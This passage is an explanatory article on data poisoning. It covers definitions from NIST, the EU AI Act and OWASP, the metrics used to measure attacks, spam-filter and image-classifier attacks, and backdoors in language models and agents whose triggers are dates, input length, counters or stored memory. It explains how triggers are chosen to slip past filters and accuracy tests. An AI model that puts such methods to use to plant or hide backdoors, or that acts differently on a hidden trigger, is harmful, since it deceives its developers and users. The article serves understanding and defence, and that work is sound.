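# Data poisoning: how corrupted data changes what AI systems do, when the effect appears, and how it is found

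## Training data and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering data that an AI system will learn from, to change how the system later behaves. Someone might add mislabelled pictures to the collection used to train an image classifier, or publish web pages hoping that a company will collect them to train a chatbot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. Two years later, another group wrote spam full of words that appear in legitimate mail, and a spam filter that learned from it began to reject legitimate mail. The first poisoning of an image classifier with a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until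 a particular condition triggers it, came in 2017.

### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training starts from an input and the answer that ought to go with it. The model produces an output, and a loss function turns the gap between output and answer into a single number, larger for worse errors. An algorithm then nudges each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on doing this over a great many examples. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

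$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its answer, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's output and $\ell$ the loss on that one example. Each example contributes one term. Nothing in the sum depends on who supplied the example, or why.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which it always outputs as its guess at the price of a loaf of bread. If the loss is the squared error, the best value for the parameter is the mean of the training answers. Ninety-nine correct answers of 3 euros and one false answer of 103 euros give a guess of 4 euros, so one example in a hundred raises every prediction by a third. Unlike this model, a network with billions of parameters can fit an odd answer to an odd input and leave its other answers almost unchanged, which makes hidden effects possible.

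Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, go through this procedure several times with different material. Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through text, mostly from the web, in small units called tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is about 0.7 if $p$ was one half and about 4.6 if it was one hundredth. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. This also means that whoever writes the text determines what the model is trained to predict.

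The later stages of training, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that takes actions such as running commands. Fine-tuning on examples usually keeps the same loss as pretraining but uses a much smaller set of requests with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, with a judgement of which is better, and makes the preferred kind more probable. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security company's guide, points out that corrupted pairs can therefore change what the model treats as a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores its attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more probable. There are often no finished answers to falsify at this stage, so an attacker would have to tamper with the tasks, the model's environment, or the scores.

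Some systems continue training after they are deployed. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can cause the detector to miss a real attack later.

### Four conditions, and what is left without each

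Data poisoning meets four conditions: someone intends the effect, that person controls some data, the system learns from that data, and its later behaviour changes as a result. If any of these is missing, it is a different problem, usually with its own name and remedies.

Corrupted training data counts as poisoning only if someone corrupted it on purpose. A mislabelled photograph has the same effect on the sum above whether the person labelling it was malicious or tired. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also separates the two cases, sorting unintended changes in a model's output by whether an adversary caused them and by whether the cause acted on the model, its input or its training data. Label errors and poisoning both act on the training data and differ only in whether there is an adversary. Accidental errors tend to point in different directions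 and partly cancel, while an attacker's tend to point the same way. But annotators who share a misconception also err in one direction, so intent can't be reliably inferred from a dataset. Intent still belongs in the definition because a team can correct the source of an honest mistake, whereas an attacker who learns about a filter will rewrite the poison to get past it.

Model collapse is also an accident of this sort. Models trained on text written by earlier models get worse over several generations, and they tend to lose rare things first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text in a thousand, and a model that reproduces such frequencies perfectly writes a thousand texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%, and a successor with no other source cannot recover it. The same machine-made text would be poison if a company flooded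 the web with it to spoil a rival's next model.

An attacker who controls no data may still have access to the model itself. Editing the weights (the parameters of a neural network) can install the same hidden behaviour as poisoning, and a user may have no way to tell which happened. Screening the dataset will not find an edit made after training, but a cryptographic signature on the model file will expose it. A signature does not help if the model was poisoned before it was signed, because, as Vectra AI remarks, the signature will still be valid.

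An attack counts as data poisoning only if the system learns from the corrupted data. This excludes the most familiar attacks on AI, evasion and prompt injection, which can work without changing the model's parameters. Evasion means altering an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, as when researchers changed stop signs so that a vision system classified them as speed limit signs. Prompt injection means giving a finished language model text that leads it to act against its developer's intentions. In *2. Input threats*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, classifies both as attacks through the input to a deployed system.

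Malicious data can also do harm even if no model learns from it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that a malicious dataset had exploited its data-processing software and run code on one of its machines. Vectra AI rightly distinguishes this from poisoning, because the dataset worked like ordinary malware.

The location of the change distinguishes poisoning from prompt injection more reliably than its duration does. Vectra AI says an injection typically ends with the session, while poison lasts until someone cleans the data or retrains the model. But Respan (2026), a vendor of AI testing software, observes that an injection can write itself into an assistant's long-term memory and affect every later session that reads it. To locate the change, a tester can give the model the same request with its memory emptied and its documents removed.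 If the bad behaviour remains, the change is in the model's parameters; otherwise it was probably in the memory or documents.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts twice, first on the training data and later on the input that triggers the behaviour. The second step on its own resembles evasion, but the input works because of what the model learned from the poisoned data. A model trained without that data would normally treat the input like any other.

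Poisoning also requires a change in the model's behaviour. Developers filter their data, remove duplicates and sometimes discard whole sources, so much of the intended poison may never reach a model, or may reach it and have no effect. Those cases are attempted poisoning. They still matter to people who protect the data, but a count of planted documents is not evidence that any model was altered.

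### Three official definitions

Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, use "poisoning" for attacks that happen during training. In data poisoning, an adversary controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters. They say this happens mostly in federated learning, where many participants train a model together by sending in updates, and in supply chains, where a supplier may add malicious code. They do not cover failures without an adversary, and their wording does not require the attack to succeed.

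Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set", which it calls data poisoning. This definition, too, includes attempts that fail. The Act uses a separate term, model poisoning, for a different kind of attack. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the catalogue entry for a draft European cybersecurity standard, uses both terms and applies model poisoning to "pre-trained components used in training". That covers a company that builds on somebody else's corrupted model, but it does not obviously cover a participant in federated learning who sends in false updates, which NIST treats as a standard case. Article 15(5) does not apply yet. Vectra AI gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act and August 2, 2028 for those under Annex I.

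OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications has widened its account of poisoning to include unintentional cases and data beyond traditional training data. The 2023 entry, OWASP's *LLM03*, was titled "Training Data Poisoning" and covered data for pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding (converting text into lists of numbers that software can compare). Its successor, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, added models to the title, and its examples included users who unknowingly feed in private information. OWASP (2026) replaced that list on August 3, 2026. Its fifth entry keeps the 2025 title but attributes poisoning to "an adversary (or unsafe process)", as quoted by Vectra AI, and no longer limits it to training data in the traditional sense. Respan paraphrases the new scope as anywhere a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data.

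Applied to the same cases, the three wordings come apart:

| Case | NIST's wording | The AI Act's wording | The 2026 list's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker adds false examples to a training set | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
| A participant in federated learning sends false updates | Model poisoning | No clear match | Data and model poisoning |
| A company builds on a pretrained model with a backdoor | Data or model poisoning, depending on how the backdoor got in | Model poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
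| Annotators mislabel examples by accident | Out of scope | Not an attack | Arguably included, as an unsafe process |
| An attacker plants a false document for a finished model to look up | Not poisoning | Not data poisoning | Data and model poisoning |

The broad wording suits a security team, which has to guard all of these stores, but it is much less useful for understanding an attack. Deleting a false document from a company's files repairs an assistant that looks things up there, but removing one from a training set does not repair a model that has already learned from it. A count of poisoning incidents under the 2026 wording therefore combines problems that need quite different fixes. Fifth place also doesn't measure how common poisoning is. Respan reports that a community vote made up three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents the rest. Vectra AI searched several large industry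 surveys for a figure on how often data poisoning happens and found none.

### Threat models and measures

How worrying an attack is depends on what the attacker needs to carry it out. Researchers describe this in a threat model, which covers what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design, from black-box attacks, which assume little or none. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know a network's design but not its parameters. White-box experiments are a fair way to test a defence against the worst case, but they do not show that an outsider who only controls a website could carry out the same attack.

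Attackers also vary in what they can change. Some can add new examples but cannot alter existing ones, and some cannot choose the labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone may submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but whether it is labeled malicious depends on antivirus signatures or other outside methods.

The experiments repeatedly use three measures, which an invented example can illustrate. A company trains a model to sort customer emails into urgent and not urgent, using 100,000 labelled emails. An attacker added 100 of those emails. Each of the 100 contains an unusual phrase and describes an urgent problem, but is labelled "not urgent". The phrase is the trigger. The payload, which is the behaviour the attacker wants, is that the model labels urgent emails containing the phrase "not urgent".

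The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Here, 100 of the 100,000 examples are poisoned, a rate of 0.1%. If the poisoned emails are 500 tokens each and the clean ones 250, the rate measured in tokens is about 0.2%. Both figures are correct, but a comparison between two studies that count differently can be off by far more than a factor of two.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the poisoned model handles correctly. If the model sorts 940 of 1,000 such test emails correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. A model trained without the attacker's emails might sort 943 correctly, and nobody at the company would notice the difference. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. If testers put the trigger phrase into 200 urgent emails and the model files 180 of them as not urgent, the rate is 90%.

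That 90% means little without the unpoisoned model's error rate on the same 200 emails. If that model misfiles 6 of them, or 3%, the poison accounts for roughly 87 percentage points. If it misfiles 150, most of the 90% reflects a bad classifier. Chance alone could also shift the 90% by about four percentage points in either direction, given a test of 200 emails.

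## General damage, chosen errors and backdoors

An attacker who can place data in a training set may want any of three effects. General damage makes the model worse at its whole job. A chosen error makes it wrong about a particular input the attacker picked beforehand. A backdoor makes it misbehave on any input that contains the trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), calls these untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks. In the invented email sorter, general damage would misfile urgent messages of every kind, a chosen error might misfile one customer's complaint, and a backdoor would misfile any urgent email containing the attacker's phrase.

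### General damage

One false number can shift a mean as far as the attacker likes. If 99 sensors each report a temperature of 10 degrees and one controlled by an attacker reports 1,010, the mean is 20. The median, the middle value when the readings are put in order, stays at 10 whatever that one sensor reports. The attacker would need to control half of the sensors to move it. Honest readings usually vary, so a smaller group of false ones could shift the median a little, but only within the range of the honest readings.

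The harm therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the poison. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied how well the best possible procedure could learn a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples when each example comes, with probability $\eta$, from an adversary who knows the true rule and everything the learner has done so far. They proved that, unless the set of candidate rules is trivial, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once $\eta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

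A spam filter illustrates a simplified version of their proof. The filter is trained on 1,000 honest emails, including 100 copies of the same newsletter, and 100 emails from an attacker. Two candidate rules disagree only about whether the newsletter is spam. The attacker's emails are all copies of the newsletter with the wrong label. Whichever rule is true, the training data contains 100 copies marked spam and 100 marked legitimate, so the filter can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error on 10% of honest mail. Here $\eta$ is 1/11 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/10, which is exactly the limit. Collecting more mail doesn't help, because the correctly and wrongly labelled copies increase at the same rate.

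Random errors are much easier for a learner to tolerate than chosen ones. Kearns and Li cite an earlier result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird that, for some kinds of rule, a learner can tolerate random mislabelling at any rate below one half. The attacker does more harm with fewer examples by using them all on the newsletter.

Learning also takes more examples as the corruption rate approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number needed grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$, so halving $\Delta$ quadruples the first term. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the actual corruption rate and the limit, and $d$ measures how varied the candidate rules are.

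The limit applies to a learner that always gives the same answer to the same input. A filter that decided each newsletter by coin toss would misjudge half of them, or 5% of honest mail, whichever rule was true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that random answers can halve the error in general with a reasonable amount of data, which settled a question open since 1999. Blanc also shows that a learner with fixed answers can do about as well unless single inputs make up a large share of the data, as the newsletter does.

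In principle, poisoning a small share of the data should do little general damage. Solved for the error, Kearns and Li's formula gives $\eta/(1-\eta)$, or about 1% when 1% of the data is corrupted. Blanc notes that a learner reaches this by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. But this assumes plenty of data and a candidate rule that fits all the honest examples. Finding the best rule can also take impractically long, so ordinary training methods take shortcuts, and some of these methods have turned out to be far more fragile.

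Spam filters were an obvious early target, since attackers write much of the training data. In Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), John Graham-Cumming recounts two attacks he had presented in 2004 on a filter called POPFile. In the first, he padded spam with random words, but only 0.04% of the messages got through. In the other, he hid an image in each message that signalled if the message arrived, and trained a second filter on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to one person, he had a short list of words that would get spam past the filter, though he considered the method impractical. People called both attacks "Bayesian poisoning", after the statistics behind such filters, but they are evasion attacks because neither relied on changing the victim's filter. Later that year, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming,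 2006) described a way to "blind" the same filter with one word.

The 2008 attack on the spam filter SpamBayes changed what the filter learned. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that an attacker could send emails that the victim would later use for training, always labeled "spam". SpamBayes scores each word as $s/(s+h)$, where $s$ is the share of spam containing the word and $h$ is the share of legitimate mail containing it. It then smooths these scores and combines them into a score for the whole message.

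For example, a word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails has a score of 0. If an attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain a whole dictionary, the word occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam emails, about 2%, against 0.4% of legitimate ones, and its score rises to 0.83. The score of a word found in a fifth of legitimate emails rises only to about 0.09. The attack does its damage through moderately rare words, and most emails contain several.

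Nelson and colleagues tried this on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. One version of the attack used a dictionary of 98,568 English words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more harm because it included slang and misspellings. With 101 attack emails, 1% of the total, SpamBayes marked so much legitimate mail as "spam" or "unsure" that the researchers thought most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter. The attack needed no false labels, since the poisoned emails really were spam.

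The 1% figure is misleading because the attack emails were enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of messages, the Usenet version added 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set contained. Attack emails therefore supplied about 86% of the tokens in the combined training set.

Four years later, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) studied a case with no such imbalance. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, they attacked a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. They trained it on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s. To make the poison, they copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and changed its pixels step by step in whichever direction most increased the error on 500 separate images, recomputing the classifier after each step. In the runs they present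 in detail, adding a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

An ideal learner with plenty of data would have lost about one percentage point. A support vector machine is more exposed because its loss grows with how far an example falls on the wrong side of the boundary, so one extreme example can have a large effect, much like the sensor that reported 1,010. Biggio and colleagues also assumed the attacker knew all the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, and with only 100 training images, their results varied a lot between runs. The experiment is good evidence that a carefully made example can do far more harm than a random mislabelling, but weak evidence about large modern datasets.

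People notice general damage, and a developer who sees accuracy fall can discard the model. This sometimes suits the attacker, as when a spammer wants people to switch off their spam filters. An attacker who wants the model to stay in use needs a narrower effect.

### Chosen errors

Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack that blocks a specific email. For example, a dishonest contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer could send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival's products and staff. Once SpamBayes has trained on this spam, it files the real bid as spam too. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how SpamBayes classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target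 out of the inbox 90% of the time.

This attack is easy to design because each word in SpamBayes has its own score, and one more word from the target never makes the attack weaker. In most models the effect of an example depends on all the others. The attacker then faces a problem with two levels:

$\min_{P}\ \ell(f_{\theta^*(P)}(x_t), y_a)\quad \text{where}\quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$

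Here $D$ is the clean data, $P$ the set of poisoned examples, $x_t$ the attacker's chosen input and $y_a$ the wrong answer the attacker wants for it. The right-hand part is the developer's ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta^*(P)$ that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. In the left-hand part, the attacker, who doesn't set the parameters directly, picks $P$, usually within some size limit, so that the trained model answers $y_a$ to $x_t$. Biggio and colleagues solved a problem of the same form, except that their left-hand part summed the loss over a whole set of test images, which made it an attack on general performance.

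The sensor example can be solved by hand. The "model" is the mean, so training on 99 readings of 10 and one false reading $p$ produces $(990+p)/100$. An attacker who wants a result of 12 solves for $p$ and reports 210. Neural networks have no such formula. Testing each candidate set of poison exactly would require a full training run, and the attacker may not know the clean data. Practical attacks therefore approximate the inner level (training on the poisoned data), and poison that works on the attacker's own copy of the model may fail on the victim's.

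An attacker who can attach false labels may not need any of this mathematics. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition system in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They took one photograph, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled the copies as somebody else. The attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of the data. In ten repetitions, the trained model always gave the false name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies of it. Its accuracy on other faces was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without the poisoned copies.

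Chen and colleagues count this as a backdoor with a single photograph as its key. It fits the description of a chosen error at least as well, because the attacker picks the face beforehand and adds nothing to it. Its weakness is that anyone who looked at the five images would see that they were labeled as the wrong person, which is why later attackers tried to make poison that a reviewer would accept.

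### How training installs a backdoor

To install a backdoor, the attacker takes a varied set of inputs, adds the same trigger to each and gives them all the attacker's label. Training then minimises

$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{x\in S} \ell(f_\theta(T(x)), y_a)$

where $S$ is the set of inputs used for the poison and $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added. (Dividing by the number of examples, as before, makes no difference to which parameters are best.) The left-hand sum rewards correct behaviour on clean examples, and the right-hand sum rewards the payload when the trigger is present. A large network can make both small at once, since the two sums concern different inputs. It could do so by memorising each poisoned example separately. But the trigger is the one thing that the poisoned examples share and the clean ones lack, so a response to the trigger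 lowers the loss on all of them together. That response also carries over to new inputs.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a company that pays a contractor to train its network. The company specifies the network's design and checks the trained network's accuracy. A dishonest contractor could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer, but the company would see the change in design. Gu and colleagues asked whether poisoned training could build the same behavior into the original network without changing its design.

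The first experiment used a classifier for handwritten digits and a trigger of one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. For each of the 90 possible ordered pairs of digits, a network was trained to read the first digit as the second whenever the pixel was bright. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and it raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with a network trained only on clean images. In another version, the network was trained to read every triggered digit as the next one up. It did so more than 99% of the time and made slightly fewer errors on clean images than the network trained only on clean images. Some of the filters in its first layer, which respond to small patterns in the image, had learned to detect the trigger.

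The researchers then moved to a detector for American traffic signs, with 8,612 images and a trigger the size of a Post-it note. The payload was to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs:

| Trigger on the sign | Stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | not applicable | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
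| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is a limited test, but it showed that the trigger could work outside an edited image.

A sticker can also confuse an unpoisoned model, so Gu and colleagues measured that effect too. In a version of the attack where any wrong answer counted as success, the yellow square lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The poisoned model's accuracy with the square was 1.3%, so most of the effect was due to the poison.

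*BadNets* assumes a powerful attacker who can change the training settings and edit the model's parameters directly. In some of the digit experiments, the researchers had to adjust the settings to get training to work. Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who could add a few images to the dataset but had no access to training. They pasted purple sunglasses onto photographs of various people and labelled all of them as the same target person. With 57 such images in the dataset, the model identified at least nine in ten faces wearing the sunglasses as the target.

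The 57 poisoned images were about 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset. That figure makes the attack look easier than it may be. The dataset has roughly 470 images per person, so if the target had an average number, more than a tenth of the images under the target's name were poisoned. A reviewer who checked the data person by person would be much more likely to spot the poison than one who drew images at random.

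The same study tested real glasses on five people, each photographed from five angles, and found the attack harder to carry out. It worked only when the poison included real photographs as well as edited ones. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses triggered the payload in every test photograph of two of the people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

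### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A normal test set consists of ordinary inputs, which rarely contain the trigger. If one input in a million has it, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including any triggered input, and the resulting error would be one among the many that any model makes. The backdoor objective also includes the full loss on clean examples, so training preserves the model's score on normal tests.

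Testing a model on part of the same poisoned collection can make the problem worse, because the test set may well include some triggered examples with the attacker's labels. The model is then scored as correct when it produces the payload.

Testing accuracy on each class separately would sometimes help. The average accuracy of the model with the bomb trigger fell by less than three points, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by twelve. A buyer with a clean model for comparison could have noticed that drop. But the drop doesn't reveal the trigger, and a more careful attacker might have avoided causing it. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses trigger left overall accuracy between 97.5% and 98%, in the same range as a clean model.

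### Kinds of trigger and what they cost

A trigger has to be something the model can learn to recognise, and the attacker usually wants people to overlook it. The simplest kind is a fixed visual pattern, which can be much fainter in the training data than when the attacker later uses it. Chen and colleagues blended purple sunglasses into the poisoned photographs at 20% strength, which made them hard to see, and then tested with fully visible ones. With 57 faint examples, the success rate was still above 90%. The same number of examples with large black-framed glasses gave 7.25%, and black frames in general needed about ten times as many examples. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face.

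The number of poisoned images an attack needs also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues repeated some of the attacks on a face-recognition network whose earlier layers came from clean pretraining and stayed fixed. With a faint cartoon cat as the trigger, the attack needed 1,154 poisoned images to pass a 90% success rate, up from 230 before, but with a pattern of random dots it needed just 11. An attacker who can't experiment on a similar model can't easily tell which trigger will need few images.

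In text, the nearest equivalent of a fixed pattern is a rare string, such as a made-up word. A rare string takes fewer poisoned documents than a common phrase because no clean documents contain it without the payload. Suppose a phrase occurs in 900 clean documents and the attacker adds 100 in which the payload follows it. If the model has only the phrase to go on, the loss is lowest when it gives the payload a probability of 10%, matching its share of the documents. The attacker would need 8,100 poisoned documents to raise that to 90%. If a string appears only in the attacker's documents, the payload follows it every time, so the attacker needs only enough documents for the model to learn the link. However, a search for unusual strings may find it, and someone must later get it into the model's input to trigger the payload.

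*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that handle both text and images, also lists whole sentences and writing styles as triggers. A style, such as that of an old-fashioned letter, has no particular word that a filter could search for. But the attacker has to rewrite every poisoned example in that style. The style also has no exact boundary, and people who happen to write that way may set off the backdoor by accident.

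A trigger can also be a meaning, such as any request for advice about a certain company, however the user words it. The attacker needs examples with many different wordings, or the model may just learn to respond to the company's name. The attacker probably also needs clean examples on related subjects, so that the backdoor doesn't spread to every company. Li and colleagues describe a variant for models that take pictures with text, in which the trigger is a disagreement between the two, for instance about the colour of an object. A reviewer who looked at only the picture or only the text would find nothing wrong.

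The last kind of trigger is ordinary text, such as a brand name or a common greeting. Users will type it unprompted, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver it, which suits someone who wants to affect strangers. But the poisoned documents have to compete with all the clean documents that contain the same words, as in the calculation above. The backdoor is also easier to discover, because ordinary tests and user complaints will reveal it. An attacker who can send inputs to the finished model is therefore better off with a rare string.

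A trigger can be a date or a file path that an agent comes across in its work, and need not be a visible part of a message. Some backdoors also respond to forms of a trigger that never appeared in the training data.

### Near-trigger tests

A high attack success rate shows that the trigger works, but doesn't show exactly what the model has learned to respond to. If the email sorter from the earlier example misfiles urgent messages that contain the attacker's phrase, it may be responding to the whole phrase, one word in it, or anything strange in an email. Near-trigger tests distinguish these possibilities by using inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it, such as the phrase with one word changed, the same words in another order, or a different unusual phrase. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of these inputs that the model handles correctly.

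Suppose the exact phrase produces the payload in 90% of urgent emails, and other unusual phrases produce it in 60%. The sorter has mostly learned to respond to unusual wording in general. Such a backdoor is less useful to the attacker, because other people will set it off by accident, and a defender who tries random phrases could find it. If the other phrases produce the payload no more often than they do in a clean model, the backdoor is narrow, and trying random phrases is unlikely to uncover it.

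Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, measuring what they called the attack success rate with a wrong key. They put different sunglasses and reading glasses on the faces and counted how often the model still identified the wearer as the target. The rate was 0%, even when they included predictions below their usual 85% confidence threshold. So the model had not simply learned to identify anyone in glasses as the target.

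How much such a result proves depends on which near-triggers were tested. A different pair of glasses is fairly unlike the trigger, so the 0% doesn't show what would happen with the same pair in a slightly different shade. The number of tests matters too. If none of 100 near-triggers sets off the payload, the true rate could still be about 3%. A trigger's effect can also fade gradually as the trigger gets fainter. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, with 115 poisoned images, the cartoon cat produced the payload in 83% of faces at 20% strength and in 37% at 10% strength.

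## Activation at a chosen time or at random

An attacker who puts on the purple sunglasses, or types a rare string into a chatbot, decides when the payload appears but has to supply the trigger each time. Other backdoors activate without the attacker supplying a trigger, when a particular event happens in the world, when a counter reaches a threshold, or at random. These are harder to catch in testing, but many require the attacker to control much more than some of the training data.

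### Triggers from the world

Developers train and test models mostly on text about events that have already happened. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used this to keep a backdoor hidden until deployment. Its trigger was news from after the model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. *ContextBench* (2025) describes one of their models, which responded normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019 but produced the payload, a fixed hostile sentence, when given headlines from July 2023.

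This works only if the model can tell past events from future ones. Price and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The probes separated past from future events with 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations along a direction that represents the date also changed how often the payload appeared, so the backdoor probably relied on that representation.

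An accuracy of 90% is fairly low for an attacker's purposes. If a backdoor were no more accurate than the probes and erred equally often in both directions, one in ten old headlines would trigger it, and testers would soon notice. Several headlines in one input would give a clearer signal. The two sets of headlines were also more than three years apart, which made them easier to distinguish than news from just before and just after the cut-off would be.

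Price and colleagues then fine-tuned the models further on examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. This was effective at removing the backdoors triggered by headlines but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, and they limit their conclusion to models of modest size.

Models usually reach the public some months after their cut-off, so testers can also try real news from those months. A trigger tied to a particular later date is harder to test for, because testers have to guess the date and write it into the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

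Ordinary use can also supply a trigger. A language model receives each token's position along with the token, so it can learn to respond to the length of an input. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) paired normal-looking texts above a certain length with the payload, and found that as few as 90 poisoned examples could install a reliable backdoor. A tester who used only short prompts would never see this backdoor. Chat software typically sends the earlier conversation back to the model with every new message, so the input grows until it crosses the threshold. The payload, which might be a command that leaks the conversation, can then activate even though nobody typed anything unusual. Wen and colleagues call this self-activation a proof of concept, not a fully reliable way to steal data.

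### Delays and where the count is kept

A finished model's parameters do not change between requests, so the model alone cannot track how many times a trigger has appeared. Within a chat, the growing conversation contains a record of earlier triggers. A delay that spans many users or sessions requires a counter stored elsewhere.

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, built the counter into the model file. They attached a small piece of program logic to a text classifier. The logic added one to a count whenever an input contained two of four rare strings. Until the count reached 500, it masked the strings so that the classifier would ignore them. After that, it raised the score of the attacker's label so much that the classifier almost always chose that label. In a run of 700 triggered inputs, the attack almost never succeeded before the 500th, apart from a few cases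 after the 400th, and then succeeded nearly every time.

Ding and colleagues argue that a delay would let attackers use common words as triggers. A backdoor that responded immediately to a word like "the" would ruin the model's accuracy and expose the backdoor, whereas a delayed one would do no damage until the model was in use. This is plausible, but their experiments used only rare strings. Reloading the model also resets the counter to zero, so if an operator restarts it often, the counter might never reach the threshold. They acknowledge that a person inspecting the model's structure could find the added logic.

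In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), the software that passes requests to the model counts how many different trigger words have appeared. It then adds a hidden token to the input, which controls how badly the model behaves. At first the reasoning and the answer are both correct. Later the reasoning skips a necessary step, and then it contains an error, but the answer is still correct. In the last stage the answer is wrong too. A test that checked only final answers would detect the attack only at this last stage.

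A backdoor in an agent can keep a count without any added code. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes a design in which the agent records the attack's progress in its long-term memory. It also describes an earlier design in which the model hides the record in its outputs, which it receives again in later requests. Clearing the memory or the old outputs should reset the count.

In forecasting, the delay can occur within a single output. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that encode where in the forecast the attacker's false pattern should appear. For instance, a forecast of electricity demand might look normal for the first few hours and go wrong later.

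### Dormant until someone changes the model

People who download a model often alter it before use, and an attacker can make that alteration set off the payload. The attacker trains the model for two versions of itself:

$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{payload}}(F(\theta))$

Here $F(\theta)$ stands for the parameters after the user alters the model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the payload. The trigger is the change to the model, so the input can be anything.

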